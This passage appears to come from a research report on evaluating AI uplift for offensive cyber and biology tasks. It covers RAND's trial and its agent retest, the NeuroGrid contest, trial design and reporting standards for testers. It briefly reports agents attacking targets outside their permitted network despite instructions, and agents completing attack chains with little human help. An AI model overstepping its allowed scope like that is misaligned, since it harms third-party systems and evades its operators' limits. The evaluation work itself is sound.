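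Rodriguez and colleagues write that newer models make fewer mistakes and tolerate poor prompts better, and they expect future trials with such models to find more uplift. A user gap measured in 2025 may therefore shrink even if no one gets better at using AI. The hands-on failures would remain unless newer models are also better at coaching people through physical work.

A replay is most reliable for a single decision, because once a newer model gives a different answer, the user's next message no longer fits the conversation. Evaluators should save the full conversations, including uploaded files, and run the replays promptly because the original model may be withdrawn.

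A future trial could separate planning from practical skill more cleanly by having participants submit a plan before starting work at the bench. Staff would then give a randomly chosen half of them a correct written plan, and the rest would use their own. The success rate among those given the correct plan would measure practical skill in ordinary participants, whereas the 41% comes only from those who had planned well. The researchers could also give the planning question to the models alone. That would take an afternoon and some computing time, a small addition to a trial that Righetti says cost $1.9 million.

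## The same hacking tasks given to people and to agents

Hacking happens entirely on computers, unlike bench work in biology, so evaluators can give an agent exactly the tasks they gave to people. Researchers at RAND did this in 2026. Most people with AI had failed the harder tasks, but a newer AI agent solved all of them.

### RAND's trial

The UK's AISI commissioned Aguirre and colleagues to measure how much AI helps attackers who aren't expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each covering all the steps of an attack. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half had no AI, and the rest could use models including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

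On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift was generally not statistically significant.

If the two skill tiers were the same size, each of the four groups had about 39 people. With groups that small, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 points between people with AI and people without. The margin of error on the 13-point difference between the tiers' gains from AI would be even larger, at nearly 30 points. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gain more from AI.

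Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping as much at every later step. An evaluator who counted only finished chains would miss much of this benefit.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The figures also exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish, their times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

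Safeguards hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of the people refused, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

### The retest with an agent

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of Claude Code on the same challenges.

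| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five or more, from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Human role | Participants carried out the attack | Researchers wrote simple prompts and dealt with stuck processes |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Solved |

The whole retest cost less than $20 in model use. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

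That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A novice could have typed the same prompts, but the researchers who typed them knew the challenges and had chosen a suitable tool. They could also tell when a process was stuck, whereas a novice might wait an hour for a program that had crashed or give up on one that was only slow.

One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so its run started partway through the task. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could similarly exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Evaluators should reset every target between runs, or they may credit one model with another's work.

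### The missing runs

Subtracting one result from the other doesn't give the user gap, because the model generation, the interface and the human role all changed between the trial and the retest. In the university hacking contest, by contrast, players and agents used the same models.

Two generations, two interfaces and two human roles make eight combinations, but two of these don't work because a chatbot that can't run commands needs a person to carry out its advice. RAND has results for two of the remaining six.

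| Models | Interface | Who directs the work | Result on the harder chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chatbot | Novice | Almost nobody finished |
| 2025 | Agent | Novice | Missing |
| 2025 | Agent | Nobody after the opening prompt | Missing |
| 2026 | Chatbot | Novice | Missing |
| 2026 | Agent | Novice | Missing |
| 2026 | Agent | Nobody after the opening prompt, except to clear stuck processes | All solved |

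The easiest missing run would test the 2025 models in Claude Code with the retest's prompts. If they solved the harder chains, the models available to the trial's participants were already capable enough, and the participants were limited by the chatbot or by how they used it. If the 2025 models failed, at least part of the change must come from the newer models.

Researchers could give novices the 2025 models in an agent. Comparing their results with those of the trial's novices would show the effect of the interface, and comparing them with the results of the same agent running alone would give the user gap. Giving novices the 2026 agent would be most useful for judging present danger, because it would test RAND's conclusion directly.

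The three effects may depend on one another. A better model may help little in a chat window if the user copies commands incorrectly, but help a lot in an agent that corrects its own mistakes. RAND would need results from all six combinations to find out.

### Evidence close to the missing runs

Some 2025 models did well as agents on other tasks. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a study that used the company's own scaffold, optimised for CTF challenges. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, the study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which RAND's participants could use. The results suggest that the chatbot interface limited RAND's participants, although a web challenge may be much shorter than a complete attack chain. Claude Code with plain prompts might also do worse than a specialist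 scaffold.

The models had improved too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 3.3 times as long over the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026. At AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months, they would become twice as long. Either increase could turn failure into success if the 2025 models were already close to succeeding, but nobody has measured how close they were on RAND's chains.

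The best evidence on the human role comes from an experiment on a different network. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a human.

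| | People without AI (20) | People with the agent (20) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |

Uplift in score was 39 points and the user gap was 10, so the agent did slightly better alone than with the average user. But users with the agent did better than the agent alone at gaining access to the internal network. A tester who reported only one of these measures could conclude that users hindered the agent or that it needed their help, depending on the measure.

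The agent working alone kept attacking one web application and found 22 weaknesses without getting any deeper. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant sent it to a different application, and it got into the internal network from there. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it found a way in. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

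These interventions kept the agent going and directed it to a target, as the researcher's messages did in the AES attack. Yu and colleagues could test whether expertise mattered by automatically telling the agent to try something else whenever it stalled. They would also need more autonomous runs, because even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people using it, a single run would have a 35% chance of failing.

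The participants had security experience, so the study doesn't show what novices can do. A real attack gives some indication. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies while agents did the legwork, though the attacker left large gaps in the work. One success shows that such an attack is possible, but not how many other novices tried and failed.

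### Who gained most in NeuroGrid

RAND's hint that novices gain most seems to conflict with reports from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams using AI agents, counting only teams that attempted a challenge.

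The elite teams' gains that news coverage emphasised were in speed. The advantage in the share of challenges solved was smallest among the top teams.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

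The NeuroGrid and RAND results point in the same direction on completion but differ on speed, since RAND's novices seemed to gain more than its technical participants. Hack The Box also says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops, even though AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges.

NeuroGrid can't show how much AI helped any particular team, because the teams chose which event to enter. Connecting an agent to the contest took some technical skill, which may have kept casual entrants out of the AI event. Only 46% of the human-only teams solved anything, compared with about 73% of the AI teams, and some of that difference could be due to who entered each event rather than to the AI.

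The contest also ranked teams by their results, so the "elite" teams weren't necessarily expert hackers. The top 5% of 120 AI teams is six teams. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth with 38 of 45 flags, mostly by launching agents and prompting them to continue when they gave up. The entrant worked more closely with the model on five of the challenges. This entrant knew how to run agents, but the result is weak evidence of how much AI adds to expert security knowledge.

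Running agents in parallel may explain some of their speed advantage, because 0ca spread the challenges across six machines. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports finishing in the top four of the human-only event while competing alone, and one person can't work on six challenges at once.

A later contest shows more clearly that strong teams choose to use agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams in a 2026 competition had agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that those "who least needed help" were the ones who brought agents. Hack The Box acknowledges that the figures don't prove agents improved the teams' results.

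### How difficulty and scoring change the answer

Even if AI gives everyone the same help, the group that appears to benefit most can change with the task. In this invented example, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four.

| Task and user | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, novice | 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 |
| Easy task, expert | 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.1 |
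| Hard task, novice | 1% | 4% | 3 | 4 |
| Hard task, expert | 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 |

AI narrows the gap between novices and experts from 70 points to 47 on the easy task but widens it from 19 points to 46 on the hard task. Measured as a ratio, however, the improvement appears larger for novices on both tasks.

RAND's harder chains were so difficult that neither group had much chance to show a gain. In NeuroGrid, the top human team solved all 36 challenges and the top AI team solved 32, so the best teams had little room to improve except in speed.

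In NeuroGrid's data, the lead of AI teams over human-only teams was smaller on "easy" challenges than on "very easy" ones when measured in percentage points, but larger when measured as a ratio. On "very easy" challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 points and a ratio of 2.2. On "easy" challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 14.2 points and a ratio of 3.4.

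The 3.2 in the headline is especially sensitive to hard challenges because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. With 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams, a challenge solved by just one team from each event would have a ratio of about 8. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7.

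A contest's length can also change how well an AI appears to perform against people. Anthropic entered Claude in a 2025 contest with about 180 teams. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

All the NeuroGrid figures come from Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training and recommends more of it in the briefing. The briefing says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both claims could be true if the briefing used medians and a few AI teams were very slow, but outsiders would need the individual solve times to find out.

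Yu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that AI can narrow differences in performance, because they assigned access to AI at random. Without AI, the best participant scored 158, about 12 times the median of 13. With AI, the best scored 135, 2.4 times the median of 56.5. The comparison depends heavily on one exceptional person in each group, and all the participants attacked the same network. Still, it fits RAND's tentative evidence better than the idea that AI mainly helps experts.

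### Choosing novices, experts or no one

Evaluators should run a current agent alone before recruiting participants. RAND's retest cost less than a restaurant meal for two. A trial like RAND's takes months, and better models may come out in that time. Repeating the autonomous run shortly before publication would show whether the trial's conclusions still apply to the models then available.

Even if the agent solves every task, a trial with novices is useful for finding out whether they can install the agent, give it a goal and keep it running. A small trial may be enough. If 20 out of 20 novices succeeded, the true success rate among similar people would probably be at least 83%. Mixed results would require a larger trial.

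Trials should usually give novices an agent. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 54% of 159 people who used AI for penetration testing mainly used general coding agents, and only 9% mainly used chatbots. Nearly all the survey's responses came from mainland China, but researchers who give novices only a chatbot now need a good reason.

People given agents may also test targets outside the permitted network. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 15 of 20 participants with AI did so, compared with 2 of 20 without it. Instructions to stay within the permitted area didn't reliably stop the agents, so evaluators should block access to all other targets at the network level.

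When an agent can't finish a task alone, evaluators can have a group of experts and a group of novices work on the task with the agent, and also rerun the agent alone several times. If the novices do as well as the experts, a little persistence was probably enough. If only the experts succeed, the task still requires knowledge that the agent lacks.

To measure uplift, evaluators need tasks that some people without AI can complete and others can't. A small pilot can find them.

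Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. This would make the tests harder and more realistic, but the score would also depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that beats two junior analysts on a night shift may fail against an experienced team, so evaluators would need a profile of the defenders too.

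## Measuring and reporting the effect of the testers

RAND's trial and retest can't show how much the testers contributed, because the model and the interface changed too. Most of the evidence on testers' expertise has a similar weakness. Measuring the testers' effect directly requires an experiment in which only the testers differ.

A study that measures the effect of testers needs participants who use the model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that evaluations more often employ people as judges. Google, for example, asked experts whether its models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such judgements show how accurate the answers are, but not what somebody could do with them or whether a better question would have produced a better answer.

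### A two-by-two experiment

The simplest design sorts testers into four groups by whether their subject knowledge and their skill with AI are high or low. Everyone gets the same model version, tools, hours and token budget, and tasks from the same set. The agent also attempts every task in autonomous runs, with a fixed opening prompt and the same token budget. Without these runs, evaluators could credit the tester and the model jointly for a solution that the model produced alone.

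In this invented example, 200 people try to break into ten test web services. Five people from each group attack each service, and nobody attacks more than one. Working alone, the agent attacks each service ten times and succeeds in 45 of its 100 runs.

| | Little skill with AI | High skill with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little security knowledge | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| High security knowledge | 20 of 50 (40%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |

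Skill with AI adds 20 points among people who know little about security and 34 among those who know a lot, an average of 27. Security knowledge adds 10 points among people with little skill with AI and 24 among those with a lot, an average of 17. Each average has a margin of error of about 13 points, so both skills probably help. Skill with AI adds 14 points more for people who know a lot about security than for those who know little, but the margin of error on that difference is about 26 points, so it's unclear whether the two skills reinforce each other.

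Comparing testers' scores with the agent's autonomous score of 45% shows which testers improved on the agent's work. Security experts with little AI skill did no better than the agent alone, while those with high AI skill scored 74%, 29 points higher. Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy when people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone. They divide the combined score by the higher of the two separate scores, so a result above 1 indicates synergy. If the highly skilled experts scored 20% without AI, their synergy would be 74 / 45, or about 1.6.

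The experiment's one serious limitation is that it groups people by the skills they already have instead of assigning those skills at random. As in the university hacking contest, people who are good with AI may have other advantages. Researchers can't randomly make novices into virologists, but they can randomise training. They could recruit only people with little AI skill and give a random half of those at each level of subject knowledge a 40-hour course in using AI. This would measure the effect of 40 hours of training, which is probably smaller than the effect of years of practice. Researchers could also give randomly chosen participants a specialist to consult, to measure how much access to subject knowledge helps.

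### Checking skills and assigning tasks

Participants should take tests of both skills before the experiment, like the ones suggested earlier for hiring testers. Putting people in the wrong group makes the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose the true success rates are 40% and 60%, but 15% of the people in each group belong in the other. The measured rates will then be about 43% and 57%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, and detecting it takes about twice as many people. Recruiting only people who score clearly high or clearly low reduces these errors, although the results may not apply to people in the middle.

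RAND published the practitioner interviews described earlier as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* in March 2026. A revised version, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that practitioners deal with differences in skill with AI by screening recruits, balancing the groups by previous experience, training everyone, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. These methods suit an ordinary uplift trial, where these differences are a nuisance. In a two-by-two experiment, training everyone could remove the difference that the researchers want to measure.

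Keeping the model constant is hard because developers can update it without notice. One practitioner noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests after such an update. If the experts take part in March and the novices in May, researchers could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of expertise. They should therefore run all four groups at the same time. Spreading the autonomous runs over the whole study also helps, because a sudden jump or drop in the agent's score would suggest that the model had changed.

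Participants can also break the rules, for instance by using a better model at home or phoning a friend who works in security. The practitioners suggest restricted laptops and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay, so that researchers can exclude their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active and idle time, since one group may have tried harder. Offering every group the same bonus for success would help even out motivation. Whoever marks the work shouldn't know which group it came from.

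If each person does several tasks, every task should appear equally often in each group and at each position in the sequence. Otherwise, practice or tiredness could make some tasks look easier or harder than they are.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose one group truly succeeds 40% of the time and another 60%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real one. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%:

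n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

Rounding up gives 95 independent results per group. A difference half as large, 45% against 55%, would take about 390.

The two-by-two design is economical for measuring each skill's average effect, because every participant counts in both comparisons. Other questions need far more people.

| Question, for a 20-point effect | People per group, of four | Total |
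|---|---|---|
| Does subject knowledge help on average? Does skill with AI? | 48 | 192 |
| Among security experts alone, does skill with AI help? (The same for any other pair of groups) | 95 | 380 |
| Is the benefit of one skill 20 points larger for people who have the other? | About 190 | About 760 |

The last row matches a rule in *Principles and Guidelines* that testing whether one factor changes another's effect takes about four times the sample.

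Both 2026 proposals for better trials set stricter standards than usual. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% risk of a false alarm for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the number of results needed per group from 95 to 160. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% risk but recommend 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. That requires 156 results per group, and meeting both standards requires 238. If the budget covers only one, higher power is the better choice here. A false alarm about testers' expertise leads evaluators to hire specialists they don't need, but a missed effect could lead them to keep using weak testers and underestimate dangerous models.

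All these figures assume that every result is independent, and ten results from one person are not. Someone who solves the first task is more likely to solve the next. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person, then:

independent results = people × tasks each / (1 + (tasks each − 1) × ρ)

Ten people who do ten tasks each produce 100 results. If the correlation between results from the same person (ρ) is 0.3, these are equivalent to about 27 independent results (100 / 3.7). To get the equivalent of 95, a study would need 36 people per group doing ten tasks each. Even with unlimited tasks per person, it would need 29 people per group. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of ρ.

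### What smaller studies can show

Few expert panels come close to 95 people. In Vaccaro and colleagues' list of public trials on harmful tasks, two by Anthropic had 8 and 10 people per condition, and OpenAI's 2024 trial had 25. Several others have no reported sample size. Cost is one reason panels are small. At €100 an hour, one group of 95 specialists working for eight hours each would cost €76,000. One practitioner who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

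The table assumes one result per person. Its approximations are generous to the smallest groups.

| People per group | Chance of detecting 40% against 60% | Difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 15% | About 53 points |
| 25 | At most 30% | About 37 points |
| 50 | About 53% | About 27 points |
| 95 | 80% | 20 points |

The typical trial is too small to detect a 20-point difference reliably. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median size of 110 people, and a study of that size with two equal groups would miss such a difference more than 40% of the time.

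A panel of ten can still detect a very large effect, such as 20% against 80%. It can also show that at least some novices can do the task with the model, since one success is enough to establish that. Failure is less informative, because even if all ten fail, the true success rate could be as high as 31%.

Small studies can get more information from each person by scoring partial progress as well as complete success. They can also test the same people before and after training with AI, so that stable differences between individuals don't affect the comparison. This design needs an untrained group too, because people improve with practice alone. Reading even ten sets of chat logs can suggest why one group did better, and a larger study can then test that explanation.

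A small study can miss a real difference between groups of testers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for showing that the testers don't matter. Researchers decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then check whether the whole plausible range for the difference lies within that limit. If both groups truly succeed half the time, it takes about 107 people per group to show that their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, and about 430 per group to show that they differ by less than 10.

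### Comparing the people who build the agent

The same approach works for elicitors, with the team as the unit. A thousand runs of one team's agent measure that agent precisely but provide only one data point about the kind of team that built it. The successive scaffolds on InterCode-CTF are therefore weak evidence about specialists in general, however many challenges each was tested on.

Each team's result is a score, which gives more information than a pass or a fail, so the number of teams needed is manageable. If the scores of similar teams typically differ from their average by 10 points, about six teams of specialists and six of generalists would be enough to detect a 20-point difference between the two groups. If scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, detecting the same difference would take 17 teams of each.

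AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a good basis for a study comparing teams of testers. AISI wrote it to make its own teams' experiments easier to reproduce and compare, because elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The protocol asks teams to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot. The baseline could be a plain, untuned agent, so that the difference between its score and each team's score shows what the team's work added.

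The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this protocol and suggests splitting the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring the model's behaviour by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. With a benchmark of 100 tasks, the final score would rest on only 20 to 30. On 25 tasks, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with few tasks should probably reserve a larger share for the final score.

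AISI's protocol gives firmer guidance on experimental method than on elicitation technique. It covers prompts, tools and how to fix glaring failures, but AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms". Skilled and unskilled testers probably differ most in those parts, so two teams could follow the checklist and still get very different scores.

### What reporting standards ask about staff

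Most evaluators will never run such an experiment, but all can describe their testers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Outsiders can use it to assess developers' reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three from spring 2025.

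Three of STREAM's criteria cover elicitation. Developers should state which versions of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they prompted the model, sampled its answers and equipped it with tools or a scaffold. For full credit, they must also report resource limits, such as the maximum number of tokens.

STREAM requires much less detail about the elicitors than about the people who mark the answers. Developers must give human markers' qualifications and affiliations, and for full credit must also state how many there were and how they were recruited. The elicitation criteria have no such requirement, so a developer could earn full credit for elicitation without reporting how many people worked on it. The closest requirement applies to attempts to get around safeguards, where full credit requires a description of how rigorous the attempts were, for example in time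 spent. The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues provide does mention six full-time researchers over eight weeks, 120 hours from red-team specialists and 40 hours from outside experts.

Uplift trials fall largely outside STREAM, which offers only preliminary guidance on them in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers running these trials to report how well the participants match the population of interest, both overall and in each group. *Frontier Lag* describes another checklist, VERSIO-AI, for published claims in any discipline about what off-the-shelf models can do.

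### A reporting list

A report on a capability evaluation should cover eight things about the testers and their work:

- qualifications: subject knowledge and skill with AI, listed separately, and how the evaluators checked them
- numbers: how many people prepared the agent, used it, helped it and marked the results, and whether they worked alone or in teams
- hours: time spent preparing the agent, and time each participant spent on the tasks
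- tools: the model version, active safeguards, scaffold, software and token budget
- attempts: how many per task, and whether one success was enough
- help given: a summary of the log, with separate scores for autonomous and assisted runs
- stopping rule: when the evaluators set it, and how much the last hours and tokens added
- match to the attacker profile: where the testers had more than the attacker would have, and where they had less

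If some of this is too sensitive to publish, evaluators can follow STREAM's advice for other sensitive details by giving the full version to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

### Two reports of the same score

Suppose two developers each test a model on 100 reserved web services, and each model breaks into 30. Both developers claim that the trained specialist profiled earlier, with six years' experience and 240 hours, couldn't get their model to break into half of such services.

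| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Four security testers with at least six years' experience and two AI engineers; all passed a test of skill with AI | "Leading security experts" |
| Numbers | Two separate teams of three, which scored 30% and 27% | Not stated |
| Hours | 480 per team | "One week" |
| Tools | Full command line, standard security software, 50 million tokens per task | Eight fixed commands, 2 million tokens per task |
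| Attempts | Five per task, with one success enough | One per task |
| Help given | None; 36% in separate runs with specialists' hints | Not stated |
| Stopping rule | Set in advance; the last doubling of hours added 1 point, and five times the tokens added 2 | Release date |
| Match to profile | More hours and more skill with AI than the specialist | No profile |

Report A supports its developer's claim. With 100 services, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the agent's true success rate on similar services is probably below 40%. The teams had more time and skill than the specialist, and further work had almost stopped improving the results. A separate team got much the same result. Even with hints from people who knew the field, the score stayed well under half. The claim holds only for this model version, this kind of service and this attacker, so it doesn't cover a funded group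 with 6,400 hours or a specialist who downloads a much better toolkit next year.

Report B has the same 9-point margin of error, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for a poor setup. The fixed commands, the small token budget and the single attempt could each have lowered the model's score, and nobody knows whether the score was still rising when the work stopped. Report B's experts may also have had little skill with AI. In the invented two-by-two experiment, security experts who were highly skilled with AI scored 34 points higher than those with little AI skill. A gain of that size would raise the score of report B's model to 64%, well above the developer's threshold.

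Report B isn't even firm evidence that the model can reach 30% alone, because the experts may have helped it during the runs. Its developer may know whether they did, and may also have records of who the experts were and how many hours they worked. A few sentences giving these details would have let readers judge the score, though they couldn't have made up for the eight commands and the single attempt.
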